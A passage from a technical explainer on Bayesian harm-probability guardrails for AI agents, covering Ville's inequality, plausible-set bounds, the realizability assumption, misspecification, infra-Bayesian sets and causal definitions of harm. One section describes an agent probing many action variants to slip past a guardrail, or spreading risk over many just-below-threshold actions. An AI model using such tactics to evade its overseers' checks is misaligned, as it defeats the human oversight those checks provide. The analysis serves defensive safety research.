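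To explain the next step, Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that isn't expected to rise, so nobody can expect to make money by holding it. Suppose someone buys the share at 10 and plans to sell if it ever reaches 200, which is 20 times the purchase price. If the probability of reaching 200 were 6 per cent, those sales alone would bring in 0.06 × 200, or 12, on average. The price can't fall below zero, so the other cases couldn't lower this average, and the buyer would expect a profit of at least 2. That is impossible with such a share, and the same argument rules out any probability above 5 per cent.

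This is an instance of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. If a supermartingale is never negative and starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most W₀ ÷ λ. As *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) points out, this generalises Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for a single moment. If Markov's inequality were applied separately at each of a thousand steps, with a 5 per cent limit each time, the chances of failure could add up, whereas Ville's inequality gives a 5 per cent limit for the whole run, however long it lasts. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey, describes Ville's limit as exact for some processes in continuous time and "quite tight" in practice.

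For the oracle, W starts at 1 ÷ P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the prior of the true theory. Applying the inequality with λ = 1 ÷ (δ × P(τ*)) gives Proposition 4.2:

With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × P(τ*).

With a prior of 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, this floor is 0.005. The failure probability is taken over the data that the true theory might generate, and the guarantee holds whichever theory on the list is true. The guarantee is therefore stronger than the calibration of the posterior average, which holds only on average over true theories drawn from the prior.

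### From the floor to a bound on harm

The plausible-set rule compares a theory's posterior with α times the weight ranked so far. That weight is never more than one, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. If α is below the floor, the true theory stays in the set for as long as its posterior stays above the floor. This is Proposition 4.4:

If α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the plausible set at all times.

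While the true theory is in the set, the set's highest harm probability can't be lower than the true one. Proposition 4.5 states the result: under the same condition and with the same probability, for every time and every action,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) in the plausible set

Unlike Proposition 3.3, which needs a minimum amount of data, this bound holds from the first observation. It also covers i.i.d. data as a special case. More data can make the estimate less cautious by removing false theories from the set.

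One can also start from α and work out the failure probability. Cohen and colleagues state their theorem this way, proving that the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − α ÷ P(τ*). In the log-file example, suppose the billing theory is true and had a prior, P(τ*), of 0.1. The cut-off of 0.04 that led the guardrail to block the deletion guarantees only a 60 per cent probability that the true theory stays in the set. A cut-off of 0.1 guarantees nothing. To get 95 per cent, the operator needs α below 0.005.

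### A weaker bound that is often empty

The floor also leads to a bound that uses the products from the product rule. If the true theory's posterior is at least δ × P(τ*), its harm probability is at most its product divided by that floor. Nobody knows which product belongs to the true theory, but the largest product on the list is at least as large. Proposition 4.3 therefore states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

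P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ the largest posterior × harm ÷ [ δ × P(τ*) ]

In the log-file example, the largest product was 0.03. With a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.03 ÷ 0.005 = 6. Every probability is at most 1, so this bound gives no information.

The problem remains even when the evidence is good. Suppose the oracle is certain that nobody uses the files, so this theory has a posterior of 1, and the theory gives a harm probability of 0.001. The bound is then 0.001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.2, still four times the threshold of 0.05. A guardrail using this bound would block every action unless the largest product of posterior and harm probability was 0.00025 or less. The plausible-set rule with α just under 0.005 would give 0.001 here, since only one theory would be left.

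Proposition 4.5 avoids the problem because its estimate is always some theory's actual harm probability, so it can't exceed 1. The small number δ × P(τ*) determines which theories stay in the set, but the rule doesn't divide by it. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider it much safer, or much more useful, depending on α, to act on the cautious theory from the plausible set than on the theory with the largest product. The proof of Proposition 3.3 doesn't carry over to an agent's data, because the true theory may never become the most probable one given that data.

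### How close the true theory can come to the floor

Raising the floor would allow a larger α, but Bengio and colleagues show that no proof can substantially raise it for every list of theories. Their example has two theories about a sequence of zeros and ones. The first digit is 1 with probability δ under the true theory and is always 1 under the false theory. Both theories treat every later digit as a fair coin toss.

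Let δ be 0.05 and the prior of the true theory 0.1. In 5 per cent of runs the first digit is 1, and the posterior of the true theory falls to

0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.0055

The posterior stays at that value because both theories give the same probabilities to all later digits. This is about 10% above the floor of 0.005. With a prior of 0.001, the gap shrinks to about 0.1%.

Suppose the guardrail in this example uses α = 0.006 instead of a value below 0.005. In the 5 per cent of runs that begin with a 1, it drops the true theory immediately and never restores it. If the false theory gives some action a harm probability of 0.001 and the true theory gives it 0.60, the guardrail then allows the action every time the agent proposes it. With α = 0.004, it would keep the true theory and block the action.

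A failure probability of 5 per cent therefore applies to a whole run rather than to each action. In most runs the guardrail may never underestimate harm, and in a few it may underestimate the same danger repeatedly. An operator who uses a single system for years sees only one run, and a long record without accidents doesn't show that the guardrail's estimates are high enough in that run, since the dangerous action may not have come up yet.

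### The price of a small prior

Under the condition α < δ × P(τ*), the cut-off α depends on the prior weight of the true theory τ*, which nobody can identify. The simulation by Bengio and colleagues gives 1,024 theories equal prior weight, so P(τ*) is 1/1,024 whichever theory is true. With δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005.

For richer lists, a prior that favours short programs commonly gives each theory a weight proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length of its program in bits. A 100-bit program then has a prior of roughly 8 × 10^−31, and α must be below about 4 × 10^−32. But 100 bits is only about 12 characters of text. A program of 1,000 characters, which is still a short description of one company's computer systems, has 8,000 bits.

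The table shows the α required in each case and two of its consequences. The plausible set can hold at most 1 ÷ α theories, because the theory ranked nth by weight has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n theories. The last column gives the typical number of nights of traffic data needed to remove the theory that only the test environment uses the PocketOS storage, if that theory and the true one start with equal weight.

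| Prior of the true theory | α must be below (δ = 0.05) | Most theories the set can hold | Nights to remove the false theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 200 | 4 |
| 1/1,024 | 0.00005 | 20,480 | 7 |
| 100-bit program | 4 × 10^−32 | 2.5 × 10^31 | 53 |
| 8,000-bit program | 3 × 10^−2410 | 3.5 × 10^2409 | 4,070 |

If a false theory predicts clearly different data, its weight shrinks by a constant factor on a typical night, so the waiting time grows only with the logarithm of 1 ÷ α. Going from 1,024 theories to 100-bit programs divides α by about 10^27 but makes the wait only seven times as long. For the rival that puts the probability of traffic at 0.79, however, the wait in the 100-bit case is about 650 years. A false theory that predicts the same data as the true one never loses weight relative to it. If such a theory predicts harm from a safe action, the guardrail blocks that action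 for as long as the theory stays in the set.

Separately, no computer could check 10^31 theories one by one, so finding the most cautious one would require search or approximation.

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the truth, but they say they can offer no general guidance on estimating that prior. It also depends on the choice of programming language, because the same theory may be short in one language and long in another. If the theory is 50 bits longer in the second language, its prior is about 10^15 times lower. They see no clear criterion for preferring one language.

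If the list of theories is infinite, no single α covers all of them, because the prior weights add up to one and some must therefore be smaller than any given positive number. An operator can choose a lowest prior weight p and set α below δ × p. The guarantee then holds if the true theory's prior is at least p. Bengio summarises the assumption behind the bounds as "a sufficiently broad prior". A broader list is more likely to include the true theory but leaves less weight for each theory, so α has to be smaller.

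### A small test, and two ways to ease the condition

Cohen and colleagues tried their imitator on a toy problem. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and describes suitable restaurants for three demanding clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the probability of a yes is one third, two thirds or one. These 12 unknown probabilities have 531,441 possible combinations, and each combination is a theory. The imitator handles some requests and refers the rest to the demonstrator. A client leaves once the recommendations are a hundred times as probable under some other set of preferences as under the client's own.

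The imitator used α = 10^−14. If all the theories start with equal weight, the truth has a prior of about 1.9 × 10^−6, and the probability that the imitator ever drops it is at most about 5 in a billion. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times per run on average. The result shows that a very small α can be workable when the theories predict different data and the demonstrator is always available to supply more. It doesn't show that the same is true for a realistic list, since the truth was on this list by design and the computer could handle every theory exactly.

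The paper also proves a limit on how often the imitator asks for help, but the limit is far too loose to explain this result. It applies to the expected sum of the cubes of the request probabilities:

number of possible actions × α^−3 × (24 ÷ P(truth) + 12)

In the toy problem this comes to about 2 × 10^50. But the sum of the cubes can't exceed the sum of the probabilities, which is the expected number of requests, about 487. So for small α, the theorem doesn't usefully indicate when the requests become rare. Cohen and colleagues regret the dependence on the cube of α and don't know whether it can be improved.

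Collecting data before relying on the guarantee can ease the condition on α, because the posterior at the end of this period becomes the prior for what follows. If half of the weight belongs to theories that confidently predict the wrong observation, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true theory. Ninety such observations would raise a prior of 2^−100 to about 2^−10. But the true theory gains very little weight from each observation if most other theories make only one mistake each, all at different steps. Even after collecting data, operators would still have to estimate the true theory's posterior without knowing which theory is true.

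The other way is to compare each theory with its own prior. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) proves that the prior of the true theory divided by its posterior is a martingale. This is the same idea as Lemma 4.1, up to a constant factor. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set of theories whose posterior is more than δ times their own prior contains the true theory at all times. This set can be used without knowing the true theory's prior.

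Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use the method to estimate the contents of an urn as someone draws balls from it. In one example with 650 green and 350 red balls, 61 draws were enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that most of the balls were green. A prior that puts almost no weight on the truth makes the confidence set larger but doesn't invalidate it.

A larger set can be a serious problem for a guardrail that acts on the worst case in the set. Suppose a theory with a prior of 10^−40 predicts the same observations as the true theory but also predicts disaster from every action. The ratio of posterior to prior is then the same for both theories, and it falls below δ only in rare runs. The false theory therefore normally stays in the set, and the guardrail blocks everything. The plausible-set rule with α = 10^−32 would leave this theory out from the start because its prior is too low, and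 later data would be very unlikely to bring it in. But the rule would also exclude a true theory with the same prior.

### An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow

A capable agent may try thousands of variants of an action that the guardrail has blocked. With many kinds of estimate, this search would find errors in the estimate. Suppose 100 candidate actions are all too dangerous, and an estimator independently has a 5 per cent probability of wrongly passing each one. The probability that at least one gets through is more than 99 per cent.

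The guarantee in Proposition 4.5 doesn't weaken in this way. It can fail only if the true theory drops out of the plausible set, which depends on the theories and the data, not on the action under consideration. While the true theory is in the set, the estimate is high enough for all 100 actions, and would be for a million. The probability that the true theory ever drops out is at most δ, but if it does, the estimates for many actions may be too low at once.

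The agent also gains nothing by delaying a dangerous action until misleading data has lowered the true theory's weight, because the floor in Proposition 4.2 applies at every moment, including when that weight is lowest. The agent can't make misleading data more likely by choosing what to observe. Whatever it does next, the expected value of W is no higher than the present value, as long as each theory gives probabilities for the results of that action and the true theory's probabilities are correct. In the PocketOS case, the agent could watch the overnight traffic, which leaves the expected value of W at 10, or read another file, which leaves W itself at 10. No sequence of such choices can raise the expected value of W, so Ville's inequality applies whatever strategy the agent uses.

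The bound applies to each action separately, so an agent could carry out many actions that each fall just below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.05 and 25 allowed actions each have a true harm probability of 0.05, independently, the probability that at least one does harm is about 72 per cent. An operator who wants to limit the total risk therefore has to set the threshold according to the number of actions, or define harm so that it covers the whole task.

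These results depend on exact posteriors and exact harm probabilities, because the agent's search could find the few actions for which an approximate estimate is badly wrong.

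## The assumption that the true theory is among those considered

The bounds on harm all assume realizability, which means that the true theory τ* is on the oracle's list and has a prior weight above zero. If either condition fails, the list is *misspecified*. Giving a theory a prior of zero has the same effect as leaving it out, because no data can raise its posterior above zero. A nearly right theory doesn't satisfy the assumption either, because some theory on the list must give every observation, and harm, exactly its true probability. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) judges that the likelihoods in Bayesian analyses almost never meet this standard.

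The proofs rely on the assumption at different steps:

| Result | Where the proof needs realizability |
|---|---|
| Proposition 3.1 | Doob's theorem allows exceptions with a total prior weight of zero, and τ* could be one of them if its own prior were zero. |
| Proposition 3.3 | The product rule's choice must match or beat the true theory's product, so τ* has to be a candidate. The last step divides by its posterior. |
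| Lemma 4.1 and Proposition 4.2 | W starts at 1 ÷ P(τ*), which is infinite if the prior is zero. |
| Proposition 4.3 | The largest product on the list is at least the true theory's product only if τ* is on the list. |
| Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 | α must be below δ × P(τ*), and no positive α is below zero. |

### A fair coin and two biased theories

Remark B.1 in the paper by Bengio and colleagues shows how badly a posterior can behave without the assumption. Someone keeps flipping a fair coin. The oracle gives half its prior weight to a theory in which heads has probability p, which is more than one half, and the other half to a theory in which heads has probability 1 − p. The fair-coin theory has a weight of zero. The posterior odds of the heads-biased theory against the tails-biased one then follow

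log odds = (number of heads − number of tails) × log [ p ÷ (1 − p) ]

With p = 0.8, each head multiplies the odds by 4 and each tail divides them by 4. The lead of heads over tails is a random walk without drift, so it passes every level in both directions infinitely often. Each theory's posterior therefore keeps moving between values arbitrarily close to 1 and values arbitrarily close to 0. Most of the time, the oracle's posterior also strongly favours one of the two false theories. After 10,000 flips, the probability that one is more than 4,000 times as probable as the other is about 96 per cent.

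The paper's main text cites this remark to show that the data must be independent, but the coin flips are independent. The posterior fails to settle because the prior gives no weight to the true theory.

To see what a guardrail would do, suppose that an action has a harm probability of 0.001 under the heads-biased theory and 0.60 under the tails-biased theory, while the true figure is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.05, each rule admits the action once heads are far enough ahead:

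| Rule | Lead of heads at which the guardrail admits the action |
|---|---|
| Best guess | 1 |
| Posterior average | 2 |
| Plausible set, α = 0.005 | 4 |
| Product rule | 5 |
| Plausible set, α = 10^−6 | 10 |

The walk is certain to reach all of these leads eventually, so a smaller α delays the failure but can't prevent it. In half of all runs, the walk reaches a lead of 10 within about 220 flips. After 10,000 flips, even the guardrail with α = 10^−6 admits the action in about 46 per cent of runs, based on a harm estimate of 0.001. If one of the biased theories had been true, the probability that this guardrail would ever drop it would have been at most 2 in a million.

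### The closest theory and a rare harm

If the true theory is missing but the data are independent, the posterior still generally concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Bengio and colleagues note that this group of theories can replace τ* in Proposition 3.1. In the coin example, both biased theories have a divergence of 0.22 from the fair coin, so the group contains both and the posterior can swing between them. If the tails-biased theory had given heads a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2, its divergence would have been 0.09 and the posterior would have settled on it.

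*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a result of this kind for very rich classes of theories and describes how fast the posterior concentrates. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that it isn't enough for the prior to put weight near the closest theory.

For a guardrail, the trouble is that the closest theory may be wrong about harm. Once the posterior has settled on a single closest theory, the product rule's estimate is at least that theory's harm probability, which can be far below the true one. KL divergence weights each error by how often the observation occurs, so errors about rare events count for little. Consider an agent that runs the same maintenance job many times, where each run finishes cleanly, stops with a harmless error, or loses data:

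| | Clean finish | Harmless error | Data loss | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Theory A | 0.70 | 0.2999 | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| Theory B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.083 |

Theory B has the right probability of data loss and theory A understates it a hundredfold, but A is closer to the truth overall because it predicts the common outcomes better. From equal priors, the odds in favour of A reach 1,000 to 1 after about 147 jobs. If the operator treats data loss as serious and sets the threshold at 0.001, the best-guess rule then allows every further job, although the true probability of harm is ten times the threshold. The plausible-set rule with α = 10^−32 keeps B for about 1,560 jobs and then drops it. Even if A put the probability of data loss at one in a million, it would still become more probable than B.

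The imbalance grows as the harm gets rarer. Understating a one-in-a-million harm by a factor of a thousand adds only about 0.000006 to the divergence per observation. Misjudging the overnight traffic in the PocketOS illustration by one percentage point adds about fifty times as much. More data doesn't help, because it only concentrates the posterior on the closest theory. Jewson contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

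Bengio and colleagues offer no such fallback for dependent data. Two examples in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to an alternative approach, illustrate why one is hard to find. In both, a learner assumes that coin flips are independent, with an unknown bias, and considers all biases equally likely. It therefore predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2). If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, the prediction converges to one half, which is the best the learner's theories allow. But if the coin produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the predictions never settle, because at the end of each run the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, and the other side then comes up for a run twice as long.

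Allowing every possible bias also makes the list of theories uncountable. A smooth prior then gives each single theory probability zero, so no α can satisfy α < δ × P(τ*). For independent data and theories with finitely many adjustable numbers, Bengio and colleagues point to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which, under smoothness conditions, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the true value. The curve's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. If the true probability of overnight traffic is 0.8, the standard deviation after 400 nights is about 0.02. A guardrail could take the highest harm probability within several standard deviations of the curve's centre, provided that harm varies smoothly with the bias. If the class omits the true theory, Jewson explains, the curve centres on the closest theory in the class and generally has the wrong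 width, so its intervals don't contain even that theory as often as they should. For dependent data, one could use the prior-to-posterior ratio from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's method, which still works when the prior and posterior are densities. In practice, a computer stores only finitely many theories, so it replaces an uncountable class with a finite list of approximations.

### Whether anyone could check the assumption

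*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the guarantee is circular. The online forum LessWrong automatically rejected this unsigned draft under its ban on text written or edited with a language model, but the argument deserves an answer. Confirming realizability requires confirming that some theory on the list models the world correctly in every detail that matters for harm. For an agent that may meet any kind of situation, that amounts to confirming that the system's world model is adequate. But an adequate world model is most of what the guarantee was supposed to supply. The draft doesn't present this as a refutation, and it acknowledges that Bengio and colleagues state the assumption openly.

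The argument overlooks the difference between knowing that one theory on a list of a million is right and knowing which one. Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 assume only that the right theory is on the list and that its prior is above some lower limit. From this they derive a limit on the harm of particular actions, including ones nobody has tried, so the proof isn't circular. The objection is sound as a complaint about evidence, since for an agent in the open world nobody knows even that the right theory is on the list.

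The draft also claims that a misspecified list leaves no fallback and that the guarantee doesn't degrade gradually. This overlooks the result about closest theories. Over a limited period, one can also derive a bound for dependent data. Suppose the list contains a theory that is close to the truth about observations and doesn't understate harm, and that α suits its prior. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the failure probability rises from δ to at most

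δ + √(D ÷ 2)

where D is the total KL divergence of the truth from that theory over the period. For the theory that puts overnight traffic at 0.79 instead of 0.8, a failure probability of 5 per cent becomes at most 12 per cent over 30 nights and 29 per cent over a year. After about 16 years the formula gives no information. An operator can't calculate D without knowing the truth, but a near miss doesn't void the guarantee at once.

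A very broad prior, such as one over every program, makes realizability more plausible because it covers any process that a computer could simulate. But such a prior requires a minute α. The oracle also has to run its theories, and *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that no learner can hold a theory more complex to compute than itself. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, add that realizability tends to fail when the environment contains systems that are as capable as the learner or can predict it. A guardrail's environment contains the agent it checks, and perhaps other AI systems and people who learn to anticipate its decisions.

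A reader of the introduction objected that learning the right theory doesn't always require simulating it. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But a learner can identify the function by asking about a network of n points that are all connected, since the answer is n for the first function and 1 for the second. Someone replied that such cases are contrived. The example helps even less for a guardrail, because after identifying the right theory the oracle still has to calculate that theory's harm probability for the action at hand.

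Another response is to allow theories that explain only part of the data. Bengio and colleagues list deriving bounds from such partial explanations as an open problem. They compare them to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. In the PocketOS case, one such story is that the live database shares the storage, so deleting that storage would erase customer data. The story leaves out nearly everything else, including the company's finances. This is a difficulty because Bayes' rule needs a probability for all the data, including data the story doesn't cover.

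Part of this difficulty has a known solution. In Cohen and colleagues' work on imitation, the theories predict only what the demonstrator does, given the history so far, and the environment can behave in any way. The same proof would work for theories that predict only the overnight traffic, given the rest of the history. Realizability would then only require one theory to be exactly right about the traffic and the harm from deletion, rather than about the whole world. Someone would still have to judge which observations bear on the harm, and the bound would not cover a danger that nobody thought to model.

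Because the assumption is explicit, critics can also test it. After 10,000 flips, the fair coin will have landed heads about 5,000 times, while the biased theories predict about 8,000 and 2,000, give or take 40 or so. Anyone who compared the counts would reject both theories, even though the posterior would put nearly all its probability on one of them. A guardrail could run such checks itself and block all but the most routine actions when every theory fits badly. These checks can refute realizability but never confirm it, and they work best for frequent events. If a thousand maintenance jobs caused about ten data losses where theory A predicts 0.1, the mismatch would be hard to miss. For a harm that occurs once in a million jobs, the warning would probably come too late.

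### Tempered and generalised posteriors

Statisticians have developed ways to update beliefs when they expect every theory to be wrong. The simplest, which Jewson reviews, raises the likelihood to a power w, usually between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)^w

With w = 0.1, ten observations move the odds between two theories as far as one observation would under Bayes' rule. In the coin example with α = 10^−6, heads must lead by 100 instead of 10 before the guardrail allows the action, and half of all runs get there within about 22,000 flips instead of 220. In the maintenance example, theory B stays in the plausible set for about 15,600 jobs instead of 1,560. Both guardrails still fail eventually, because tempering makes each update to the posterior smaller without changing its direction.

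The guarantee still holds under tempering when the true theory is on the list. In the proof of Lemma 4.1, the sum of Pⱼ(z) over all observations becomes a sum of Pⱼ(z)^w × P*(z)^(1−w). By Hölder's inequality this is never more than one, so the expected value of W still can't rise. An operator who suspects misspecification can therefore lower w so that theories leave the plausible set more slowly. But false theories also stay in the set for longer, and some of them will cause safe actions to be blocked. Jewson describes several methods for choosing w, many of which aim to make the stated uncertainty match what repeated sampling would show. In general, no single w achieves this for every quantity.

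A larger change replaces the likelihood with a chosen measure of error, or loss:

generalised posterior ∝ P(τ) × exp(−loss of τ on the data)

This lets the operator decide which errors matter. Suppose the loss in the maintenance example scores only how well each theory predicts whether a job loses data, and ignores the difference between a clean finish and a harmless error. Theory B is exactly right about data loss, so it now gains on A and reaches odds of 1,000 to 1 after about 190 jobs. The guardrail would eventually block the jobs, as it should.

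Choosing the loss creates further problems. Doubling the loss leaves the best theory unchanged but makes the posterior concentrate twice as fast, and Jewson stresses that nothing in the method determines the right scale. An arbitrary loss also breaks the martingale argument, which requires each theory's probabilities to add up to one. Many losses in this literature were designed to limit the influence of outliers, because the ordinary likelihood severely penalises a theory that gave a tiny probability to something that then happened. For a guardrail, the outlier may be the only accident on record, and a loss that reduces its influence could discard the most useful observation.

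### Sets of distributions in place of single ones

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they point out that even a prior over all programs leaves out the device needed to compute its posterior, because that device would have to solve problems no program can solve. They therefore try to learn properties of the environment, such as "every other bit is a 0", without describing the rest. A hypothesis becomes the set of all probability distributions with a given property, and the learner judges each option by its worst expected result over that set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule.

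A guardrail for the coin example might use the hypothesis that the probability of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, a set that includes the fair coin. If the harm probability falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.001 across that range, the worst case is 0.60, and the guardrail blocks the action no matter how far ahead heads are. The plausible-set rule also takes a worst case over several distributions, but each of those is a complete theory, and one of them has to be true. When each hypothesis is a set, the truth only has to lie inside one of the sets. This makes realizability easier to satisfy, but Kosoy and Pathak state explicitly that the class must still contain a true hypothesis.

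Anything a hypothesis leaves unspecified counts against the action, because the guardrail uses the highest probability of harm the hypothesis allows. A hypothesis that covers only overnight traffic allows any result from deleting the storage, so its highest harm probability is 1. For the guardrail to allow the deletion, the hypothesis would have to put an upper bound on the probability of harm, which requires knowledge of backups, ownership and the provider's recovery process. A hypothesis can therefore omit these details and still block an action, but it needs much of that detail before the guardrail can allow one.

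The guarantees proved so far also differ from what a guardrail needs, because they concern *regret*, the amount by which a learner's total reward falls short of what it could have earned by knowing the true hypothesis from the start. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options, and proves a bound on regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) improves the constant in that bound, making it proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of its square. If each accident reduces reward by one unit, a square-root bound over 10,000 rounds still allows about a hundred avoidable accidents, multiplied by that constant. The 2024 bound also holds only on average and for a number of rounds fixed in advance, whereas Proposition 4.5 covers every action at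 every time with probability 1 − δ.

Learners achieve low regret partly by trying things out. One of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithms deliberately picks an option whose possible results its current estimate can't account for, and if there is none, it picks the option that looks best on an optimistic estimate. A guardrail could use the sets and the worst-case rule, but not this way of learning, because it has to block actions in exactly those cases.

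Updating a set is also harder than applying Bayes' rule to each member. Kosoy and Appel give an example in which a player sees a fair coin land and then calls "heads" or "tails". In one environment, a correct call earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In the other, either call earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, calling "tails" earns 1 and calling "heads" earns 0. Before the flip, the plan with the best worst case is to call "tails" whatever the coin shows, which guarantees an average of 0.5. Matching the coin guarantees an average of only 0.25. But if a player sees heads and considers only the payoffs after heads, both calls have a worst case of 0. To stay consistent with the original plan, the infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of the value each environment would have given if the coin had landed the other way. A guardrail that judged whole plans by their worst case would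 need a similar record.

The framework has so far run only on small problems. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learners in an environment whose uncertainty no prior could reasonably describe. Kosoy and Pathak found a learner that runs in polynomial time when the options and outcomes form balls in ordinary space and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints. They also proved that several small extensions of this case are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them probably don't exist.

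## Defining harm and learning about it from data

Realizability requires some theory on the list to give harm exactly its true probability, but it doesn't define harm, and Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave the definition open. Their proofs require only a yes-or-no event H to which each theory gives a probability, so they apply equally to lost data, a dead patient or a broken company rule. Developers don't have to write down a formal safety constraint, but they do need a process that produces information about harm. The paper leaves building one to future work.

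### From predicted states to a harm probability

In the simplest setting, an agent in state s considers an action a, which leads to a next state s′ and a reward r. The theory gives the probability of each result. A separate specification, P_harm, gives the probability that a state counts as harmful. Together they give

P(H = 1 | s, a, τ, D) = Σ [ P(s′, r | s, a, τ) × P_harm(H = 1 | s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states and rewards. Some invented figures for the PocketOS deletion reproduce the harm probabilities of 0.01 and 0.95 used earlier:

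| Next state | P_harm | Probability if test storage only | Probability if shared with live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| No customer data lost | 0 | 0.985 | 0.04 |
| Data lost, restored within an hour | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Data lost for longer | 1 | 0.005 | 0.94 |
| **Harm probability** | | **0.01** | **0.95** |

In some settings harm is part of the observed state, for example as an entry in an incident log. P_harm is then 1 for harmful states and 0 for all others, and the oracle can learn about harm from the data. If the deletion went ahead and did harm, that one observation would multiply the odds of the shared-storage theory over the other by 95. But learning this way requires accidents, or records of other people's accidents.

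In other settings nobody observes harm, and a program has to calculate P_harm from the predicted state. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a language model that encodes human knowledge and preferences, though they acknowledge it might be unreliable. Observations can't correct a fixed P_harm. If it wrongly assigns 0 to any loss that starts in a test environment, the bounds still hold, but for an event that leaves out those losses. Acting on the most cautious theory doesn't help, because every theory uses the same faulty specification.

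The formula also covers only the next step. Switching off backups destroys nothing at the time, so the formula won't account for the later harm unless P_harm is high for a state without backups or the theory includes consequences further ahead. The framework allows both, because the harm probability can be any function of the theory, the context and the data.

### Outcomes and causes

Other researchers have tried to define harm itself using causal models. These models describe how variables influence one another, so researchers can use them to calculate what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

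Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the actual result with the result of a default action, such as giving no treatment:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 20 per cent of patients die, yet doctors prefer the first. On this definition the first treatment harms nobody, because everyone who dies would have died anyway. The second harms 10 per cent of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated.

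Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, agree that the first treatment is less harmful, but put the harm at 16 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second. They object to comparing each treatment only with no treatment, because doctors could also have chosen the other treatment. The second treatment would have cured four in five of the 20 per cent who die after the first, which gives the 16 per cent. They also reject the test of whether a patient would have died anyway, because a drug that kills someone causes that death even if the disease would otherwise have been fatal. The second treatment therefore harms all of the 20 per cent it kills.

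A guardrail could use any of these definitions for H, with different results:

| H = 1 when | First treatment | Second treatment | Decision with C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient dies | 0.20 | 0.20 | block both |
| Richens and colleagues' harm occurs | 0 | 0.10 | admit the first only |
| Beckers and colleagues' harm occurs | 0.16 | 0.20 | block both |

The yes-or-no definition that Beckers and his co-authors had given in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) fits H most directly. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of utility, in place of a better outcome. The later paper measures the size of the harm as

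max(0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative) − actual utility)

A single yes-or-no variable doesn't record how severe the harm is, since H is 1 whether the agent destroys one booking or all of them. An operator could define separate variables for harms of different severity and set a lower threshold for the worse ones.

Under a causal definition, a theory's P_harm also can't be a function of the next state alone, because the state after treatment shows that a patient has died but not whether she would have lived without the drug. Richens and colleagues point out that outcome statistics can't settle such questions. If we know only that half of untreated patients and a fifth of treated patients die, the share of treated patients whom the treatment killed and who would otherwise have lived could be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent. This is true of both treatments. Theories at either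 extreme predict the same trial results, so no amount of trial data can distinguish them. If both theories are in the plausible set, the guardrail uses 0.20 and blocks even the first treatment. To allow that treatment, the oracle would need evidence about how the drug works.

The gate that Bengio and colleagues describe in LawZero's July 2026 paper avoids this difficulty. It compares the odds of H with and without an answer, which requires only two predictions and not knowledge of what would have happened to a particular patient. If the fallback is no treatment, each drug lowers the probability of death from 0.50 to 0.20, so neither adds any risk. Harm that would have happened anyway also doesn't count against the system. The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and the paper leaves cases where withholding is itself risky to a separate analysis.

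### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

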